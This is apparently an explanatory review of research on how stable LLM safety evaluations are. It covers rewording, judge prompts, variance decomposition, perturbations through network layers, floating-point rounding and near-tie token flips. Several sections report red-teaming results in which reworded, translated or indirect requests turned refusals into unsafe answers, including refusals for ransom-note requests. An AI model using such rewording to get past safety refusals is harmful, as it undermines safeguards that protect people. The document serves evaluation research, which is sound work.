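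To measure how many new failures repetition alone would produce, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times and counted the requests that became unsafe in any rerun. The count was 0 out of 370 for both models they checked, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 1.0%. DeepSeek-V3's wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but none of the verdicts changed. For these two models, then, nearly all of the new failures (9.2% and 6.2% of requests) come from the rewording. Zhou and colleagues did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect, or at temperatures above 0.

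Differences between the two tests probably explain why Larsen's flip rates under greedy decoding, at 5% to 12%, were above the floor of zero. Larsen's models were smaller, and the judge had three labels instead of two and ran at its default temperature of 1 instead of 0. Larsen's requests also included copyright ones, where flips were most common, while Zhou and colleagues' set has no copyright category.

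The floor doesn't account for a judge that consistently misreads answers in one language, so Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement between the person and the judge on unsafe answers was 0.92 for English and 0.82 for Chinese, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A few rewordings also changed the request. The judge rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the three translation-based forms, but in only 82% of the indirect questions. Leaving out the altered requests made little difference to the results.

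The new refusals of harmless prompts are about as common as the new unsafe answers, so rewording seems to change individual verdicts in both directions rather than simply weakening safety training. This evidence is weaker because the harmless prompts cover different topics and Zhou and colleagues report no floor for them.

Sensitivity to wording also depends on what the user asks for. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), which covers GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, small rewordings flipped more than 20% of refusals for some kinds of written material, such as ransom notes. For working malware, no rewording got past a refusal in either model.

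### Changing the judge

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge. Zhang wrote three versions of each of these four combinations.

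| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3's measured harmful rate nearly tripled across versions of the judging prompt, even though its answers stayed the same. Most of this variation came from surface wording. Among the three versions that combined claim-by-claim assessment with an expert persona, the rate ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%.

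Copyright was again the most sensitive category. The harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points across the 12 sets of instructions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, so they could shift the overall rate by about ten points on their own. The overall rate, averaged over the six models, varied by about 12 points, so most of that variation probably comes from disagreement about what counts as a harmful answer to a copyright request. Verdicts on chemical and biological requests were much less sensitive to the instructions, with a harmful rate that varied by 4.3 points.

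The instructions mattered less when the models' safety scores were far apart. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every version of the instructions, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the instructions in 84% of Zhang's statistical resamples. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) similarly found that the choice of judge accounted for more of the variation in scores when the models compared were all safety-trained.

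Zhang had no human labels, so it isn't clear which instructions gave the most accurate rate. Studies with human labels suggest that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is judging. Zhou and colleagues' judge agreed well with a person on plain and reworded requests. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on answers to adversarial attacks and greatly overstated how often the attacks worked.

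Judges' consistency also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess translated and paraphrased versions of the same answers. Verdicts were more consistent on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Raw agreement can overstate consistency. One judge's safety verdicts on the regulated-advice answers agreed 98.7% of the time across six languages, but this was barely above chance because nearly all of its verdicts were the same.

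A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers when its instructions are fixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare the same pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. This figure is probably higher than for a typical safety verdict, because the judges were comparing the quality of closely matched answers and Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers.

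### Separating the sources

Testers need a nested design to separate the effects of wording, sampling and judging. They write several wordings of each request, collect several answers to each wording, and have the judge score each answer several times. Differences between scores for the same answer come from the judge. Differences in scores between answers to the same wording, beyond those caused by the judge, come from sampling or rounding. Any remaining differences between wordings come from the wording itself.

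*Brittlebench* (2026) gives the statistical version for tests with an answer key. Let Y be 1 or 0 depending on the verdict, D the test item and P the wording. The variance of a single verdict then splits into three parts:

Var(Y) = Var[E(Y|D)] + E[Var(E(Y|D,P)|D)] + E[Var(Y|D,P)]

The three terms measure differences between items, between wordings of the same item, and between runs of the same wording. For a safety test, the last term also includes the judge's inconsistency, and separating the two requires judging the same answer repeatedly.

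Suppose a request gets an unsafe verdict 10% of the time in one wording and 30% of the time in another. Averaged over the two wordings, the rate is 20%, so the variance of one verdict is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The difference between the wordings contributes 0.01, and variation between runs contributes the other 0.15. The second wording is three times as likely to get an unsafe verdict, but a tester who saw one answer to each would usually see no difference, and could even see an unsafe verdict only for the safer wording. One run per wording isn't enough to separate the effect of wording from variation between runs, so *Brittlebench* treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound.

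Larsen isolated the judge's share of the flips by looking at requests where all five greedy answers were identical, so the model couldn't be responsible for a flip. Qwen 2.5 had 154 such requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. So at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips, or 11%, were judge noise. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the rest of the 876 requests, it would produce about 51 flips, well over half of the total. This extrapolation is rough, because requests with identical answers may be easier or harder to judge than the others. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on just 1 of 643 such requests, so hardly any of its flips need be judge noise. Because the judge was much noisier on one model's answers than on the other's, a correction worked out for one model can't simply be applied to another.

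When Larsen kept only the answers on which two different judges agreed, the flip rate for Llama and Qwen 2.5 fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions against attributing the drop to judge noise, since the filter also discards answers that really are borderline.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, did a fuller analysis of the judging stage. Three judges scored 141 answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, with five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. Messing then estimated how much each factor contributed to uncertainty in the average safety score:

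| Source of uncertainty in the average score | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the same rewording | 12.4% |
| Rewording that shifts all judges alike | under 0.5% |
| Repeating the same judgment | under 0.5% |

Zhang's results seem to contradict the tiny share for rewording because Zhang used a single judge. With one judge, its own reaction to a rewording can't be separated from a shift that all judges share. Messing found that the individual reactions matter, rather than the shared shift, so averaging over several judges reduces the effect of rewording.

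The tiny share for repeats also applies only to averages. Messing notes that noise between repeats is large for single items but almost vanishes when many are averaged. Rerunning a judge eight times makes its verdicts on individual answers more reliable, but does little to improve the overall score if the judge is consistently too strict.

### Larger models

Most of the models in these tests are small or were old by late 2026. There is less evidence on large recent models, and much of it concerns behaviour other than refusing harmful requests.

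*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how commercial models rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of testing and 3 of 20 in another, and its behaviour was mixed even at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website but gave the statement the same score in every run through the API. Repeating the prompt through only one of these routes would not have revealed this difference.

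*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that carry out office tasks with email, calendars and files. The requests are innocent, but a careless agent can do harm, for instance by revealing an employee's planned departure in a shared calendar. Each model attempted each of 110 tasks five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%.

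DeepSeek V4-Pro failed in every run on 48.2% of tasks and flipped between safe and unsafe on another 42.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in every run on 53.6% and flipped on 22.8%. These rates may not be typical of office work, because Li and colleagues built the test from tasks on which another strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in two out of three runs.

Judge errors could account for part of the variation. The judge matched the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of the attempts they checked. If the other 10% were independent errors, even a perfectly safe agent would get five safe verdicts on only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better than that, so the errors on its attempts must be rarer or cluster on the same tasks. A score that requires five safe verdicts in a row is still very sensitive to a judge that marks safe attempts as unsafe.

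Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured sampling and wording separately on large models, but for gambles instead of refusals. They offered each model a choice between a sure payment in game tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and estimated the sure payment at which it was indifferent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this figure had a standard deviation of at most 0.034 tokens between runs. It moved by at most 0.004 tokens across most of the 37 rewordings that left the information unchanged. For Claude Opus 5 the corresponding figures were 0.31 and 0.86 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but these are measures of spread, so larger numbers mean less stability.)

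The three steady models mostly chose the option with the higher expected value, which doesn't change when a gamble is reworded. No similar calculation settles how to answer a borderline request, so their steadiness may not extend to refusals.

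## How a small disturbance grows or dies inside the network

The studies described so far compare prompts with answers. Other researchers have followed a perturbation from the embeddings through the layers to the logits. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents it at that point. Two slightly different prompts produce different hidden states, and each further layer can widen or narrow the difference.

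### How far two wordings drift apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the layers above a given point as a function. It takes a hidden state h and returns the log probability of one particular next token, such as the letter of the right option. If h changes by a small amount Δh, calculus gives the approximate change in the output:

Δ log P ≈ g · Δh

Here g is the gradient, which lists how quickly log P rises with each number in h. The product of two vectors can never exceed the product of their lengths, so:

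|Δ log P| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖

Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions in the 12 templates of Zhuo and colleagues. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ between two versions of a question rose from near 0 to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank with depth, but too little to stop the bound from rising. They conclude that models are sensitive to prompts because the distance between equivalent prompts grows inside the network, which leaves the bound too high to ensure equal outputs.

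But a high upper bound doesn't mean that the change is large. If ‖g‖ were 0.05 and the distance 70, the log probability could change by at most 3.5, enough to change the token's probability 33-fold. The change reaches that limit only if Δh points exactly along g. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.018. If Δh pointed in a random direction relative to g, the log probability would typically change by about 0.06, which is a change of about 7% in the probability itself.

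The formula is also only an approximation, and it can fail when the change is big. The function x² has a gradient of zero at x = 0, so the formula gives a bound of zero there, yet moving to x = 2 raises the function by 4. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. The change in log probability for a given pair of prompts is a single number, and the formula gives a separate bound on it at every layer. If those bounds held exactly, only the lowest would matter, so a bound that rises with depth doesn't show that sensitivity builds up with depth.

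The distance of 70 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the hidden-state vectors are. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng et al., 2025) found that hidden states in Qwen2-14B grew by about 32% per layer up to layer 9 and 8% per layer after that, or roughly a hundredfold in total. If two states grow a hundredfold while the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them grows a hundredfold too.

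This weakens Liu and Chu's comparison with ResNet, an image classifier. In ResNet, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. But Liu and Chu scaled the ResNet vectors to length 1 before measuring, so no distance could exceed 2. The language model's distance of 70 can't have come from vectors scaled that way, so the two results don't show that language models scatter similar inputs while image classifiers gather them.

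Their intervention is more informative. They ran one version of a prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from another version, and let the remaining layers run. They then compared the output with that of the second version. These are the average differences in log probability for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge:

| Where they replaced the hidden state | Difference in log probability | Equivalent ratio of probabilities |
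|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference fell in all 11 models. Some of this drop was inevitable, because copying hidden states from the second run into the first makes the outputs more alike, and copying them at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which the runs can diverge again. If Liu and Chu had copied the hidden states of every token, the difference would have been exactly zero. It probably stayed above zero because attention still brought in information from the rest of the first prompt.

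Some of the twelvefold gap may come from how the templates end rather than from how well the model handles the question. Several templates end in "Answer:", after which an option letter is the natural next token, while others stop right after the last option. The letter's probability could be much lower in the second case, even if the model would go on to choose the right option. Hua and colleagues found the same problem with rigid scoring. The different endings would also help explain why, in 9 of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the logit than the question did.

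Liu and Chu also found that, in most models, typos moved the hidden states furthest, stray spaces and punctuation moved them less, and paraphrases of one to three words moved them least. Human readers usually find a typo more trivial than a paraphrase, but a typo can split a common word into unusual tokens.

### Which parts stretch and which shrink

To find out where perturbations grow, Jaca and colleagues took a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and computed Jacobians for the separate parts of each layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each output changes per unit change in each input. Multiplying it by a small incoming perturbation gives the outgoing one.

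They report the largest stretch in any direction, called the spectral norm, and the average squared stretch over random directions. The first can be above 1 while the second is below 1. For example, a block that multiplies one number by 1.2 and another by 0.1 has a spectral norm of 1.2, but its average squared stretch is (1.44 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.73. It stretches a perturbation in the worst direction but shrinks a typical one.

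The feed-forward block, which works on each token separately, had a spectral norm above 1 in every layer. Its average stretch was also above 1 except in the first few layers, so it usually enlarges even a random perturbation.

Attention computes a weighted average over tokens, and a perturbation can pass through it by changing the values being averaged or by changing their weights. Averaging alone can't enlarge a change in the values, although the fixed matrices applied along with it can. Changing the weights can also enlarge a perturbation. For example, if two tokens have values 10 and −10 and equal weights, their average is 0. Raising the score behind the first weight by 0.2 shifts the weights to about 55% and 45%, which moves the average to about 1, five times the change in the score.

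This second effect would vanish if attention put all its weight on one token, but Jaca and colleagues found the weights well spread out in every layer. Attention's spectral norm was above 1 throughout and grew roughly with the square root of the prompt's length. At that rate, a prompt four times as long would double the largest possible stretch.

Normalization works against this growth. Before each block, it divides the hidden state by the state's root-mean-square size. This removes any part of a perturbation that only makes the state longer or shorter, so the states (3, 4) and (6, 8) come out identical. Normalization divides the rest of the perturbation by the same size, which shrinks it if that size is above 1.

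The residual connection then adds the block's output to the unnormalized hidden state. This carries the original perturbation forward, including the part that normalization removed from the block's input.

Each of these measurements covers only one component. To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues perturbed a single token and tracked the size of the perturbation through the whole network. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. They think it shrank because the network was narrowing down to a next token.

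The contraction occurred where the feed-forward blocks stretched most. A perturbation can shrink there if it points away from the stretched directions, or if the block's output partly cancels what the residual connection carries. So a large spectral norm in one component doesn't mean the network as a whole amplifies perturbations. The layer results were similar in a second model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini.

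In the middle layers, the size of the perturbation was proportional to its starting size raised to the power 0.993, so doubling the starting perturbation almost exactly doubled the result. Any smooth calculation behaves this way when the perturbation is small enough, whether or not it is chaotic, and this exponent is not a Lyapunov exponent. For the smallest perturbations, the difference in the middle layers stayed at about 0.0005 however small the starting perturbation was. That is roughly the gap between neighbouring numbers in the experiment's 16-bit format, so rounding determined its size.

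### An exponent measured across layers

Li and colleagues adapted the Lyapunov exponent to layers. If a tiny perturbation of size δₘ at layer m has size δₙ by layer n, their quasi-Lyapunov exponent is:

λ = ln(δₙ/δₘ) / (n − m)

If a perturbation grows from 0.01 to 0.08 over four layers, its quasi-Lyapunov exponent is ln(8)/4, or about 0.52. It is called "quasi" partly because each layer applies a different function, while the classical Lyapunov exponent describes a system that applies the same rule at every step. Whether language models meet the definition of chaos depends partly on whether depth can count as time.

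In practice, Li and colleagues measured one layer at a time. They gave Qwen2-14B the input "Cats are animals", changed a single number in the hidden state of one token, and checked every number in the next layer. They labelled a number divergent if it changed by more than the original perturbation, and convergent otherwise. Most numbers were convergent after perturbations in shallow layers, while many were divergent after perturbations in deep layers. They infer that the deeper layers contain chaotic regions.

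This seems to be the opposite of the early growth and late contraction that Jaca and colleagues found, but the two methods measure different things. Each hidden state in Qwen2-14B has 5,120 numbers. If a perturbation of 0.01 in one number changes all 5,120 numbers in the next layer by 0.005, the number-by-number method labels every one of them convergent. Yet the total length of the perturbation is now 0.005 × √5,120, or about 0.36, which is 36 times larger than before. The method can therefore miss growth in the perturbation as a whole, which a Lyapunov exponent should capture. Results from a few positions in one short sentence are also weak evidence for a general pattern.

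Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5% of activations to zero in every layer, and the model's accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions. But the experiment changed the calculation at every layer, not just the starting point, so it's more like changing the 4 in the logistic map than starting from a slightly different x.

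### Rounding errors as perturbations

Hidden states can change slightly even when the prompt stays the same, because rounding makes sums depend on the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab shows that in language models, this order mostly doesn't vary because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, though that is a common explanation. When the same matrix multiplication ran 1,000 times on one GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

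The batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, changes the order of addition. With many requests, the software can give each sum to a single core. With only a few, that would leave most cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results. Each method gives the same answer every time, but the two methods' answers can differ slightly.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by rewriting the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The ordinary routines produced 80 different versions among 1,000 greedy answers to one prompt, while the new routines produced 1,000 identical answers. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on one test workload.

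How much the order matters depends on the number format. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three formats in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. BF16, the usual choice for running models, stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 stores 10, and FP32 stores 23. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

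A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters answered the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 under different set-ups. Its answers differed somewhere between set-ups for over 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the set-ups. Like rewording, rounding made individual answers unstable but left the average fairly steady.

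The average varied much more on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 9.15 points. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. When Yuan and colleagues instead sampled 64 answers to each problem and averaged them, the standard deviation across six set-ups was 0.37 points.

They also looked at the points where two runs first chose different tokens. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model chose "have". The logit margin had fallen from 0.125 to almost zero. BF16 can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so for logits of that size, a single rounding step could close the gap.

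FP32 makes such changes rare, but it doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues tested LayerCast's calculations on three types of GPU and never got identical bits on all three, though the differences were usually too small to change the chosen token. Their own method fixes the order of additions in advance, and its matrix multiplications matched to the last bit on all three GPUs in every case they tried. It was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

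Cooper and colleagues also found a prompt change that looked like a hardware fault. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made the answers to up to 37.6% of prompts appear to differ between GPUs.

### Three regimes

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, argue that rounding makes language models chaotic. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in FP32. For an embedding x, they added a perturbation of size ε in a direction v and computed the change in the final hidden state f(x) per unit of perturbation:

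D = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

For a smooth function with exact arithmetic, D settles at a fixed value as ε shrinks. In the real programs they found three regimes:

- When ε is tiny, rounding wipes the perturbation out, the output doesn't change by a single bit, and D is zero.
- When ε is slightly larger, the perturbation survives and alters the rounding errors throughout the network. Those errors don't shrink along with ε, so dividing by ε gives an enormous D in almost any direction.
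- When ε is larger still, the network's real response outweighs the rounding errors, and D depends on the direction in the ordinary way.

Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic. To measure it on ordinary prompts, they increased ε in tiny steps and divided the change in the hidden state at each step by the size of the step, a ratio they call the instability. The prompts were harmful requests from AdvBench and TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions.

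| Model | Prompts | Median instability | Mean instability | Average logit margin | Lowest logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.6175 | 0.6175 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.5351 | 0.5035 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.6196 | 0.6196 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.9767 | 0.9767 |

Any rounded calculation gives a milder version of this gap between a median of zero and a mean in the millions. If a program rounds x to two decimal places and x rises in steps of 0.00001, the result stays the same for 999 steps out of 1,000 and jumps by 0.01 on the other. The slope is zero at almost every step and 1,000 at the jumps, although the unrounded function has a slope of 1 everywhere. The mean slope is still 1 because every jump goes the same way. In a network the jumps can go in many directions, and Islam and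 colleagues averaged their lengths, which can't cancel out.

The last two columns matter more for the model's behaviour. In three of the four rows, the lowest margin in the sweep equals the average margin to four decimal places, and in the fourth it is 6% lower. So for a typical prompt, these perturbations were far from changing the next token, though the averages could hide a few prompts that were close to a tie. Harmful requests weren't consistently less stable than ordinary questions, since mean instability was higher on AdvBench for one model and on TruthfulQA for the other.

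The most striking evidence for chaos is a set of maps showing which of two tokens has the higher logit after each of many tiny perturbations. Islam and colleagues made them with the prompt "The capital of France is", where one token would normally be well ahead, so they first altered the embedding until the top two logits were nearly equal. They then perturbed it by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions at once and recorded the top token at each point. The results formed between 779 and 866 separate patches, and about 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens.

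The researchers constructed the tie shown in these maps, so the maps don't measure how often ties occur. The network's largest real stretch for this prompt was 615, so a perturbation of 10⁻⁸ could move the final hidden state by only about 0.000006. Rounding errors can easily exceed a change that small, and near a tie they then determine the winner almost at random. Islam and colleagues describe the resulting patchwork as fractal, but a true fractal boundary has structure at every scale. When they repeated their measurements of D in a 64-bit format, the rounding-dominated regime moved to much smaller perturbations, which suggests that the patchwork comes from the number format rather than the function the network computes.

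Their own remedy also leaves an ordinary, finite sensitivity once the rounding errors average out. A single measurement in the most sensitive direction gave a stretch of more than 900. When they added random noise of about 10⁻⁹ to the inputs and averaged ten measurements, the estimate fell to about 600, close to the correct value of 615, and it stayed there with up to 4,000 measurements. That stretch is still large, but it applies only to the most sensitive direction. The stretch was 31 in the 50th most sensitive direction and practically zero in the least sensitive of the 4,096 directions.

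Islam and colleagues also link rounding to failures in multi-agent systems, in which several models work together. They cite failure rates of 23% and 31% from earlier work and state in their discussion that numerical effects explain them. They ran no experiment with more than one agent, so this explanation is a guess. Misunderstood instructions or lost information could cause such failures without rounding.

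### Does rounding noise build up with depth?

According to Islam and colleagues, the instability starts with an "avalanche effect" in the early layers, where a tiny perturbation either dies out or grows rapidly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the growth of rounding noise more directly, by running the same texts through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at different batch sizes. In BF16, changing the batch size shifted the hidden states by about 1% of their length in the two larger models and 0.5% in Gemma.

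The noise grew by a median factor of 1.01 per layer, or about a third over 29 layers. In 29 steps, the logistic map would multiply a small gap by around 500 million. Khatri concludes that there is no exponential amplification. Unlike the distance of 70 in Llama-3.2-3B, these distances are relative to the length of the hidden state, so they can't grow just because the hidden states do.

But Khatri's earliest measurement came after the third layer, so it can't rule out rapid growth before that point. Jaca and colleagues saw their perturbations grow fastest in the first few layers. Both results fit a network that amplifies a perturbation early and then keeps its size roughly constant.

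A 1% change in the hidden states rarely changed decisions based on them. Khatri trained 768 probes, which are small classifiers that use hidden states to sort texts, for instance into spam and ordinary messages. Developers use similar probes to monitor models for misuse. Changing the batch size or number format for the same text changed only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts.

The model's own choice of token was less stable. In BF16, a different batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, compared with 0.4% in FP16. In FP32, no token changed for any of the 5,610 inputs per model. Where the generated texts had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, about 170 times the rate for identical prompts.

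## How one changed token redirects a whole answer

A perturbation changes the logits by some amount, large or small, but it changes the text only if the software picks a different token. That token becomes part of the input to every later pass, so the model is then continuing a different text.

Suppose greedy decoding is partway through a problem, and only two tokens have a realistic chance at each step:

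| Step | Leading token | Runner-up | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let | First | 2.6 |
| 2 | me | us | 1.4 |
| 3 | check | count | 0.2 |
| 4 | the | whether | 0.9 |

The smallest margin in the table is 0.2, so a perturbation that moves every margin by 0.15 leaves the output as "Let me check the". A perturbation that lowers every margin by 0.25 keeps the first two tokens but puts "count" ahead by 0.05 at step 3. The model then computes step 4 from "Let me count", so the last row of the table no longer applies and quite different tokens may lead.

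Once the two answers differ by a token, the size of the original perturbation hardly matters. The difference between "check" and "count" is the same whether the former runner-up won by a margin of 0.05 or 2.

### Near-ties

Real outputs do diverge where the margin is small. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) studied speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses the next few tokens and the model checks them all in one pass. With exact arithmetic, this gives the same text as producing one token at a time, only faster. On a GPU, the two methods round differently, and speculative decoding changed 60% of 150 answers from Qwen3-0.6B, each up to 128 tokens long. Rerunning the one-token method on 60 prompts changed no answers.

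They made two other changes that affect only rounding, and found 296 first differing tokens in all. Every one had a logit margin of 0.375 or less in the original run, compared with a median of 3.12 over all positions. Many of the rival tokens were harmless alternatives. One answer continued "Two-thirds of the remainder are to" with "her" in one run and "family" in the other.

The amount of rounding error seems to matter less than where it falls. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, and 49% to 100% of greedy answers differed, depending on the model and test. The error accumulated over 22 layers did not predict which tokens would change, but the margin predicted this very well. Its median was about 0.00001 where answers split and 5.9 at matched points in answers that stayed the same.

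*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) puts the two factors into one formula. For small random disturbances, it implies:

chance that a token changes ≈ ½ · ρ · (average change in the margin)

Here ρ is the density of near-ties, the share of positions per unit of margin just above zero. The factor of ½ is included because only half of the changes favour the runner-up. In Khan and Kumar R's data, 8.1% of positions had a margin of 0.25 or less, so ρ is roughly 0.32. A disturbance that changed the margin by 0.05 on average would then change about 0.8% of tokens, and a disturbance half that size would change about 0.4%.

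### The experiment with perturbed prompts

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in this process. They used greedy decoding with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They made several copies of each prompt's embeddings and added a different random perturbation to each copy, usually of length 0.00035 or 0.0004. They then compared the resulting texts, and the hidden states behind each token, in pairs.

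In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off.

The texts start out the same partly because of the experiment's design. Jaca and colleagues chose perturbations too small to change the first token, because larger ones would have reduced the experiment to comparing two unrelated prompts. They found that the texts still diverged later, and did so abruptly.

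An exponential curve fits such a jump badly, so Jaca and colleagues also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated until the two runs first choose different tokens. A short time means high sensitivity. They compare this measure to the Lyapunov time of a chaotic system, which is the time a small gap takes to grow by a fixed factor.

That comparison can be tested, because the two times should depend differently on the size of the perturbation. In the logistic map, a starting gap ten times smaller delays the separation by only about 3.3 steps. If instead a perturbation doesn't grow from token to token, and the texts split when they reach a near-tie that it can overturn, then making it ten times smaller should make the wait about ten times longer, because such near-ties are ten times rarer. The main experiments covered only a twofold range of sizes, from 0.00025 to 0.0005,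 which is too narrow to distinguish these two patterns.

Jaca and colleagues also tested how the perturbation gets from the prompt to the token where the texts split. Since only attention carries information between positions, they restricted it to a window of the most recent tokens and varied the window's size:

| Attention window | When the texts split |
|---|---|
| One token | Never |
| Very small | Almost at once |
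| Intermediate | Never |
| Large enough to keep the prompt in view | After a delay |

With a window of one token, nothing can pass between positions. With a very small window, the last few perturbed tokens of the prompt dominate the model's first choices. An intermediate window contains enough context to keep the first choices the same. The window then moves along until it holds only generated tokens, which are identical in both runs. Traces of the prompt can reach somewhat further, since each layer reads states that the layer below computed from an earlier window, but with 28 layers this extra reach is limited. Once the prompt is beyond that reach, the two runs have the same input and must continue in the same way.

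So a perturbation that has not yet changed a token can die out completely during generation. In the full model it survives because attention goes back to the perturbed prompt at every step. The stability at intermediate sizes may have another cause, though. A model trained to attend to its whole context may generate repetitive text when it can attend to only a little of it, and repetitive text may have few near-ties.

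### Edited prompts, rounding and random draws

An edited prompt, a rounding difference and a random draw can all make two texts split, but they work differently.

An edit stays in the context and affects the logits at every step, and its effect can be large. Liu and Chu found that changing the template altered the probability of an option letter about twelvefold on average in one model, which is enough to overturn a logit margin of more than 2. An edited prompt can therefore change even a clear choice at the first token.

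Rounding differences arise afresh in every pass and are tiny, so they change only near-ties.

Random sampling can change a token even when the logits are identical and the top candidates are not nearly tied. Rounding would practically never change the token at a position with Khan and Kumar R's median logit margin of 3.12, but sampling can. If there are only two candidates at that position, the runner-up has a probability of 4.2% at temperature 1, so two independent runs produce different tokens there about 8% of the time.

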